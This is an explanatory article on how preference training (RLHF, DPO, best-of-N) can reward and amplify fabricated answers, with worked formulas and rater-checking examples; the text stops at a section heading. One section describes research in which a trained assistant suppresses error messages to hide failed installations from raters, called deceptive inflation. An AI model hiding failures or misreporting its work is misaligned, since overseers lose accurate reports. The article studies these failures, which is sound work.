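# How preference training can reward and amplify hallucinations in language models

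## What preference training optimises and what raters can check

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat assistant. It starts from a *base model*, a neural network that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents in a stage called pretraining. People called *raters* compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one, though sometimes a second model does this. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters choose. The method suits qualities that raters can judge by reading an answer, such as clarity or politeness, but they often cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is true.

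Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of an obscure scientist who appears in one obituary and a couple of conference programmes. The model has no reliable record of the answer, so it can either invent a town or say that it does not know. An invented town looks like an answer, and a rater who wants to check it has to search for the scientist's birthplace and may find nothing.

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The invented town belongs to a narrower class, *fabrication*, in which the model makes up specifics (a name, a date, a citation) that it doesn't know. "I don't know" is an *abstention*. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) use the first two terms differently in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They also count answers that depart from the user's instructions or from a document the user supplied as hallucinations, and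 they keep "factual fabrication" for claims that nobody can verify, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of a "Parisian tiger". Here, fabrication also includes made-up claims that can be checked, such as a birthplace that a parish register could refute.

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its record: about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, borrow the comparison with a weather forecaster, whose 70% forecasts should be followed by rain about 70% of the time. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer or the certainty the answer expresses in words, and the two can differ. A calibrated model can still fabricate. Asked where someone was born, it may spread its probability over forty towns, none above 5%, which fairly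 reflects how little its training text contained. When the software draws an answer, the model will still name one of the forty, perhaps in the same flat tone it would use for Einstein's birthplace.

Base models fabricate even before preference training. Pretraining fits a model to the patterns of text, and "the chemist was born in" is nearly always followed by a place. But no pattern links a person's name to a town, so the model can learn the right place only if the fact appears in its training data, preferably many times. Einstein's birthplace appears often, while an obscure scientist's may appear once or never, so the model can learn to give a place without learning which one is correct. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the share of facts that appear only once in the training data sets a rough lower bound on a base model's error rate. The open question is whether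 preference training makes fabrication more or less common. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists preference training as one of three explanations of hallucination, alongside the statistics of pretraining and a proof that no language model can be right about every input.

### From example answers to a reward score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual recipe, which OpenAI used to tune GPT-3 to follow instructions. The resulting model is called InstructGPT. The first step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT) and the model is trained to imitate them. The SFT model is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of later steps, including the raters' choices, because a comparison with the base model would also include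 the effect of the written examples.

The SFT model then produces several answers to each prompt, and raters compare them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Meta's annotators wrote prompts and chose between two answers to each, producing over a million comparisons in total (*Llama 2*, 2023). In the scientist example, a rater would compare the invented town with "I don't know".

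People cannot judge every answer that training goes through. In the work behind OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, that meant a million summaries. Developers therefore train another network, the *reward model*, to predict what raters would choose. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

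$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters pick the invented town over the abstention three times in four, the best-fitting score for the town is higher by log 3, about 1.1. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

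In the last step the language model itself changes. Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model at this point, the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Training raises the policy's average score and charges it for moving away from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

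The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model, usually the SFT model. The term with $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score of the answers that $\pi$ gives to prompt $x$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_0$, averaged over the answers that $\pi$ gives, and it is zero when the two models agree. The factor $1/\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The whole procedure, from comparisons to optimised policy, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

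Developers include the penalty because the reward model's scores are much less reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. Pushing too hard for higher scores leads to *overoptimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls, as OpenAI found with its summaries.

In the formula above and everywhere below, β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), so a larger β pushes the policy harder towards high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and Meta's *Llama 2* use β for the penalty coefficient itself, so a larger β there means a smaller change to the policy. The *Llama 2* coefficients of 0.01 and 0.005 therefore become β values of 100 and 200 here. The coefficient of 0.001 in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant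 with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) becomes 1,000, and the researchers suspected that they might not need the penalty at all. These values cannot be used to rank the laboratories, because each reward model has its own scale.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability equals its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this solution gives the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the Bradley–Terry fit can run directly on the policy. Training on each recorded choice raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, including when the preferred answer is the one that names the town.

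*Best-of-N* selection leaves the policy unchanged. Software draws N answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. N, like β, controls how far the answers can move from the starting model's, and they stay fairly close. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) puts the divergence at no more than log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. Meta's developers also fine-tuned their model on the highest-scoring answers, which makes selection a kind of preference training too.

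### Rater error and reward-model error

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that "human feedback" can refer to. The first is true correctness, which developers want and which typically takes experts without a time limit to establish. The second is the rater's judgment, which one person makes in a few minutes. The third is the reward model's score, which approximates the rater's judgment and is the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

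Scoring by actual correctness would penalise the invented town, but it wouldn't by itself determine how to rank "I don't know", which makes no claim about the birthplace. Developers have to choose. Kalai and colleagues propose a reasonable order for scoring tests, in which a right answer earns a point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses points.

*Rater error* is the gap between whether an answer is correct and whether the rater judges it to be. A rater finds the name of the town specific and helpful, and chooses it over the abstention without looking it up. A reward model that perfectly fit such choices would also score the town higher, and more comparisons of the same sort would only reinforce that preference.

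*Reward-model error* is the gap between the rater's judgment and the reward model's score. For example, raters may have looked up every birthplace and rejected every invented one, while the reward model, which can't look anything up, has learned to favour fluent prose. More comparisons or a larger reward model can narrow this gap, as can giving the reward model the same information as the chat model. Meta's developers started their reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model because they reasoned that a reward model with different information could end up favouring hallucinations.

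Rater error depends largely on the *checking rate*, the share of comparisons in which the rater verifies the factual claim before choosing. Anthropic's researchers told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only honest answers. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* also states that the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and that the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing dead web links, which one click would have exposed. Other facts, such as a birthplace, can take an afternoon to check, and OpenAI conceded that collecting enough human judgments would take a long time for questions that need long research. Agreement among raters is no substitute for checking. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a respectable rate for such varied work, but raters who all skip the check can agree on an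 answer that gives the wrong birthplace.

A reward model's own error can look the same as an error it learned from raters. Anthropic's reward model strongly preferred a polished account of US presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, over an apology and "I don't know the answer". The researchers suggested that the model scored the account too highly because a person had written it, whereas the model had trained only on answers from language models. That would make it a reward-model error. But crowdworkers who were not checking facts might well have picked the same answer, and without their votes on that pair, either explanation is possible.

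Some common tests can detect a reward model's errors but not the raters' errors. Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to evaluate a policy trained against the other. Both halves came from the same pool of raters, so they contain the same kinds of mistake. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) replaces the human rater with a much larger "gold" reward model and treats its preferences as the truth. This is a sensible way to study how a small reward model fails, but it excludes rater error by design.

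### Training in rounds

A policy trained against a reward model soon produces answers that score higher than most of those the reward model learned from, and the scores are least reliable in that higher range. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes this to the reward model's training data, which come from the initial model and so contain mostly low-scoring answers. The usual remedy is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect raters' judgments of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, train a policy against the new scores, and repeat.

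Anthropic's researchers updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks and added 22,000 comparisons to their older data. Meta's developers also worked from weekly batches and produced five successive versions of their model. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits both projects with showing that this iterative method improves models significantly. It is also slow and expensive, and not everyone did much of it. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the comparison and optimisation steps could be repeated indefinitely, but they took most of their comparisons from SFT models.

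Collecting new comparisons helps correct reward-model error, but it does not change what raters check. If raters do not look up birthplaces, they will approve the invented birthplaces in the second round that the first round encouraged.

How a habit such as inventing towns could carry over from one round to the next depends on the training set-up. Anthropic's researchers trained a new model each round instead of continuing with the last one, so the habit could have carried over only through the comparisons. At Meta, it could also have carried over through imitation, because each new version was trained to imitate the best-scoring answers of earlier versions.

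*Reward drift* is a change over training rounds in what the learned reward favours, away from what the developers meant it to measure. For example, a reward model might mildly favour named towns in round one, but favour named towns with a street address and a date by round four. The policy need not be the cause, because a change of raters can also move a reward in either direction. Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, for the better in the researchers' view. In *feedback-loop amplification*, the policy's answers shape the comparisons, which shape the next reward, which pushes the next policy further the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this as "evaluator–policy co-adaptation", in which the two often settle on shared blind spots.

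An incentive to fabricate, growth in fabrication over training rounds, and its persistence in released chatbots are separate claims that need different evidence. The incentive exists if the learned reward scores a fabrication above an abstention when the model lacks the fact, and a single set of comparisons can test that. Testing for growth takes at least two rounds with fresh comparisons, and preferably a single long round with the same total amount of optimisation as a control, since harder optimisation alone could produce the same rise. Even a strong incentive might not lead to growth, because raters who repeatedly see confident claims about birthplaces might start checking them. Any growth may also not persist after release, since products come with search tools and further training that may cancel it.

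## When a learned reward favours fabrication: the mathematics

If the learned reward scores an invented birthplace above "I don't know", training against that reward should produce more invented birthplaces. The increase depends on how often the starting model invents them, how big the difference in reward is and how strongly training optimises for the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out this relation in their paper on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Their theorem holds for any behaviour that one can score in a single answer, but they apply it only to agreement, so its application to fabrication is not one of their findings.

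### How optimisation changes the rate of a behaviour

Take one question that the model cannot answer from its training, such as the obscure scientist's birthplace. Let $g(y)$ equal 1 if answer $y$ is a fabrication and 0 otherwise, so that the average of $g$ over the model's answers is its fabrication rate. The exact solution of the RLHF objective, on which DPO also relies, is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

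where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers. The new fabrication rate is the average of $g$ under these probabilities, which is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the old rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

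The numerator in the middle is the definition of a covariance, and $Z$ is always positive. Fabrication therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy. The right-hand side doesn't involve the trained policy, so a developer with a reward model could draw a few hundred answers from the starting model, label the fabrications, and forecast the direction of the change before training.

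Since $g$ is either 0 or 1, the result also has a simpler form. Let $p$ be the starting fabrication rate and $p_\beta$ the rate after training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among fabrications and among all other answers. Then

$$\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Training multiplies the odds of a fabrication by $m_1/m_0$, so it can increase those odds only if they start above zero. For example, a model that almost never gets Einstein's birthplace wrong has almost no wrong answers for the reward to reinforce.

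When the push is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in the rate is approximately

$$\beta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r) = \beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of fabrications minus the average reward of the other answers. With a starting rate of 20%, a gap of 0.55 and a β of 0.1, the fabrication rate goes up by just under one percentage point. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive gap guarantees an increase for every β up to some limit. They do not say how large the limit is, and it can be tiny.

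Best-of-N selection follows a similar formula, except that only the order of the scores matters, so a reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 5. Suppose the starting model invents a town one time in five and otherwise abstains, and every invented town scores slightly above every abstention. Best-of-4 then returns an abstention only if all four draws are abstentions, which happens 41% of the time. The fabrication rate rises from 20% to 59%, and with N = 16 it reaches 97%.

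### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Comparisons between two invented towns, or between two abstentions, carry no information about how the groups stand relative to each other. The gap comes entirely from *mixed comparisons*, which set a fabrication against an answer of the other kind. Define

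$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is a random fabrication, $y_0$ a random answer of the other kind (both from the starting model), and $P$ the true probability that a rater picks $y_1$. If raters' choices really follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, its mean reward gap is exactly $B$. That completes the chain from raters to behaviour, at least for small β: when the average log-odds favour fabrication, the reward does too, and training raises the rate.

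Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in existing reward models. They took trivia questions that came with a wrong hint ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was about the same for smaller and larger reward models.

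They then sorted the prompts by the direction of the gap and ran best-of-N on a different model's answers. As the theory predicts, agreement with the user rose with N where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The test does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's.

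The reward favoured the correction on 60 to 70% of prompts. The other 30 to 40%, where it favoured agreement, may be partly an artefact, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model might simply score the more encouraging style higher. They also started from finished reward models, so the experiment does not show whether raters' choices caused the gap.

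How far this carries over to invented birthplaces is uncertain. The paper's definition of sycophancy requires a user who signals a false belief, and explicitly excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. A bare question about an obscure scientist contains no such belief. The algebra still applies unchanged, but the 30 to 40% figure does not, so someone would have to measure the gap between fabrication and abstention separately.

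### How much checking is enough

An example with assumed numbers shows what such a gap could do. Suppose raters compare invented birthplaces with abstentions. When a rater looks the town up, the fabrication wins only 5% of the time. When nobody looks it up, it wins 70% of the time. If each comparison has the same chance $c$ of a check, the fabrication wins a share of

$$0.05\,c + 0.70\,(1-c)$$

At a checking rate of 10%, the fabrication wins 63.5% of comparisons, so the reward gap is log(0.635/0.365), or about 0.55. Suppose also that the starting model fabricates on 20% of such questions and abstains on the rest, so the odds of fabrication are 0.25. Training with β = 4 multiplies these odds by $e^{4 \times 0.55}$, or about 9, which raises them to 2.3 and the fabrication rate to about 70%. At a checking rate of 50%, the fabrication wins 37.5% of comparisons, and the same training cuts the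 fabrication rate from 20% to about 3%.

| Checking rate | Comparisons won by the fabrication | Reward gap | Fabrication rate after training (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 88% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 0.55 | 70% |
| 20% | 57% | 0.28 | 44% |
| about 31% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 | 3% |

The fabrication breaks even when it wins half its comparisons, which happens at a checking rate of about 31%. This threshold doesn't depend on β or the starting rate. A larger β only makes the outcome more extreme on either side of it.

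The break-even rate depends mostly on how often fabrications win when raters don't check, and on how much raters dislike hedging, which has to be measured. If an unchecked fabrication won 90% of the time, raters would have to check 47% of comparisons to break even, compared with 10% if it won 55% of the time. Penalising caught errors more harshly would matter much less. Even if a checked fabrication never won, the break-even rate would only drop from 31% to 29%.

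Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the amplification, which is to subtract a penalty of $(1/\beta)\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every offending answer whenever that number is positive. In the example at a 10% checking rate, the penalty is 0.55, the same size as the gap. For sycophancy, this correction needs a detector for whether an answer agrees with the user, which is often clear from the text. For fabrication, it would need a detector for unsupported claims. Developers who had a reliable one could use it to check the raters' comparisons in the first place.

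### Why the starting model guesses

The 20% starting rate was an assumption too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument that *Nature* published, set a general lower bound on a base model's error rate. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Someone shows it a series of texts, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them random errors, and the classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. For any model,

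$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text.

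The bound can be worked out for a single birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no record of the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is one half, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model picks a date at random, its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

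For facts without a pattern, this leads to the rough bound set by the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once. If many birthdays have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. The full bound subtracts a correction for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This correction lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points with a million examples and half a point with a billion.

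A finished chatbot can still avoid fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out in their summary for OpenAI that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The bound applies to a model that is calibrated to its training text, and later training can change that calibration.

Missing knowledge does not explain every hallucination either. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its settings. In many of the cases where a model made an error, it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts one at a time. Abstaining would not be the right response to those questions, since the model had the facts it needed.

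### Grading with an answer key

Kalai and colleagues also argue that guessing survives later training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability $q$ earns $q$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $q > 0$. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, at 20.6% to 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most of them.

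The size of the penalty they propose for wrong answers decides how cautious a model should be. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess earns $q - (1-q)L$ on average. That is positive only when $q$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the examiner therefore sets

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini's results above score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini's score −56.2, so the ranking reverses. In the birthplace example, where no town had more than a 5% chance, any penalty above about 0.05 would make a guess lose points on average.

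They also want examiners to state the penalty in the question, and they tested the effect on four frontier models. The models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer watching only that number would drop the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty the researchers tried. (At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

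This argument is about which models developers choose to build and release. It applies to preference training only if raters behave like the benchmarks, and they differ in how they treat wrong answers. Right-or-wrong grading gives no points for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score only because some guesses turn out right. A rater who does not check can prefer the wrong town to the abstention, so the incentive to guess remains even if the model has no chance of being right.

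The assumed numbers from the checking example can be used to compare raters with a right-or-wrong benchmark. The comparison also assumes that a right answer wins 95% of comparisons when a rater checks it and 70%, like any other answer, when nobody does. At a checking rate of 10%, right answers score 0.97 above an abstention and wrong ones 0.55 above it, which is equivalent to an exam that gives a wrong answer 57% of the marks for a right one. At a checking rate of 50%, wrong answers score below an abstention. This is equivalent to an exam that gives 1 mark for a right answer and deducts about 0.33 for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 25%. If raters check everything, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. These equivalences hold for weak training, where the mean reward decides. Raters can thus be either worse or better than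 a right-or-wrong benchmark, depending on how much they check.

A language model that grades in place of a person can have the same weakness. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. WildBench uses a model to grade responses to real user conversations. Its instructions allow 5 or 6 points out of 10 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for an answer that does not help the user, so "I don't know" could easily score 3 or 4.

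However, in the 2025 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues note that several studies found fewer hallucinations after RLHF and DPO, including fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is compatible with the checking example, since raters can often recognise a conspiracy theory without looking anything up, but would need to look up an obscure birthplace.

### Raters who cannot see everything

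*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only part of what happened, unlike the raters so far, who could have checked but sometimes chose not to. These raters form a belief about the rest and reward the average value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF and DPO both find the policy that looks best to the rater, whatever its true value.

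Their smallest example is a software assistant that must install a graphics driver and then a second package, CUDA. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, and the rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the failure. The rater assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to the second possibility.

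Suppose that not attempting the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because hiding a failure makes things worse. If the rater believes that a silent log conceals a failure with probability $p_{\text{hide}}$, they value the silent log at $-6\,p_{\text{hide}}$ and a visible error at −5. A successful installation looks the same with or without the suppression command, so only the failures matter, and hiding them earns a higher rating whenever $p_{\text{hide}}$ is below 5/6, or about 83%. When Lang and colleagues simulated this set-up with a synthetic rater, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where their formula predicted.

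They call this failure *deceptive inflation*: compared with the truly best policy, the trained one makes the rater overestimate it more and looks better as a result. Making raters more suspicious can lead to another, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In their example, an assistant that installs NumPy successfully prints a long log that the user doesn't want, because a sceptical rater would read silence as a sign that it had skipped the job. They prove that when RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the rater, the trained policy must show at least one of the two. (The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation.)

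An invented birthplace resembles the silent log because the rater sees a confident sentence and has to guess whether it is based on knowledge. A trusting rater will reward it. The comparison is imperfect because the software assistant in the mathematical model has the information that the installation failed, whereas a language model that invents a town lacks the correct one. But fabrication can still meet the definition of deceptive inflation, which requires no intent, only that the rater's overestimate and the apparent value both increase.

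In this model, the apparent and true values would agree on average if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that the policy invents 90% of its obscure birthplaces would mark them all down accordingly. But the policy changes from round to round, and raters' beliefs may not keep up. Developers could instead build the rater's beliefs into the training, and in three of four small test cases this led to the best policy where standard RLHF had failed. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case did not contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted. The same could happen with birthplaces, because if raters never find out which towns are wrong, developers cannot infer from their choices how much a wrong town would bother them.

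### Assumptions that can fail

The direct link from raters to reward assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. A real reward model may have been trained on no comparisons about this scientist, or about any obscure scientist, so it extrapolates the score from other questions. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap stays positive as long as raters' tilt is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed comparisons. With the tilt of 0.55 from the checking example, and all true and fitted probabilities between 30% and 70%, an average error below about 11 percentage points guarantees a positive gap.

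There may also be no set of scores that fits the raters' choices. In one of the paper's counterexamples, raters prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b, so no ranking is consistent with all three preferences. In that example, the average log-odds favour one group of answers by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour the other group by 0.07.

The formula for the trained policy also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which matters a great deal when β is large. At Meta's β of 100, and with a reward on the same scale as in the example, a gap of 0.55 would multiply the odds of a fabrication by $e^{55}$, and the model would practically never abstain. This number is not a forecast, because real training has limited time and a limited network, and its result will usually fall short of the optimum.

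Strong optimisation can reverse the change in the fabrication rate, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives increasing weight to the highest scores as β grows. Suppose every fabrication scores 1, and the honest answers score 0 except for 5% that score 3, perhaps because they tell the user which archive to write to. Fabrications have the higher average reward, and at β = 1 their rate rises from 20% to 26%. At β = 2 it falls to 8%, because the few high-scoring honest answers now receive most of the weight.

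Raters who punish detected errors very heavily can also break the link. A mean reward gap is an average of log-odds, and a near-certain loss has large negative log-odds. Shapira and colleagues prove that one kind of answer can win almost every comparison and still have the lower average reward. Suppose a tenth of fabrications include a dead web link that every rater clicks on, so they lose 9,999 comparisons in 10,000, while the rest go unchecked and win 70% of the time. Fabrications then win 63% of all comparisons, but their mean reward gap is −0.16, so very weak training reduces them.

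That protection disappears once β exceeds about 0.04. Training removes the fabrications with dead links and promotes the rest, which nobody checks. At β = 4 the overall fabrication rate reaches 87%, compared with 70% when raters spread the same checking evenly over all fabrications.

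## How errors could compound over training rounds: the theory

If the reward favours invented birthplaces, one round of training makes the model produce more of them, by an amount that the single-round formula predicts. The comparisons that developers collect between rounds might then reverse that increase or add to it. Most of the theory on this question deals with reward-model error.

### Pushing harder against a fixed reward model

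*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when optimisation continues against a fixed reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

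The gold score followed a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25, which best-of-N reaches at an N of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked higher. Larger policies, to the researchers' surprise, did not overoptimise more.

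They link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the small reward model's score is the gold score plus random noise. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise, and if the noise varies as much as the gold score does, only half of any gain in the small model's score is also a gain in the gold score. This slows the gold score's rise, which lowers $a$, but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall, and most of $b$, to answers unlike those the small model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length that the data never reached.

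*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 replacing the gold score.

More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

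$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to work with. They checked the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. By their bound, doubling 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only a few per cent.

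Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking, and the growth kept nearly the same shape. This is reassuring about careless raters whose mistakes go both ways, but not about raters who regularly prefer an invented town to "I don't know".

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the falling part of the curve to the mismatch between the SFT model's answers, on which the reward model was trained, and the policy's later answers. A reward model too simple to match the raters' preferences everywhere will match them best where it has the most data. Even with unlimited comparisons of SFT answers, it would still be fitted to those answers instead of the policy's later ones.

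Their remedy reuses the old comparisons and changes how much each one counts. The weight of a comparison is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

so a comparison whose two answers have each become three times as likely counts nine times as much. Such weights vary wildly for long answers, and in the language-model experiments the researchers flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. They also moved the anchor of the KL penalty, so that each stage of training penalised distance from the previous policy instead of the SFT model.

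On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, three stages of this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. In a separate single run, ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the anchor alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, which suggests that the anchor accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Developers therefore have a practical reason to move the anchor, and that choice matters a good deal for fabrication.

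### Why fresh comparisons were expected to help

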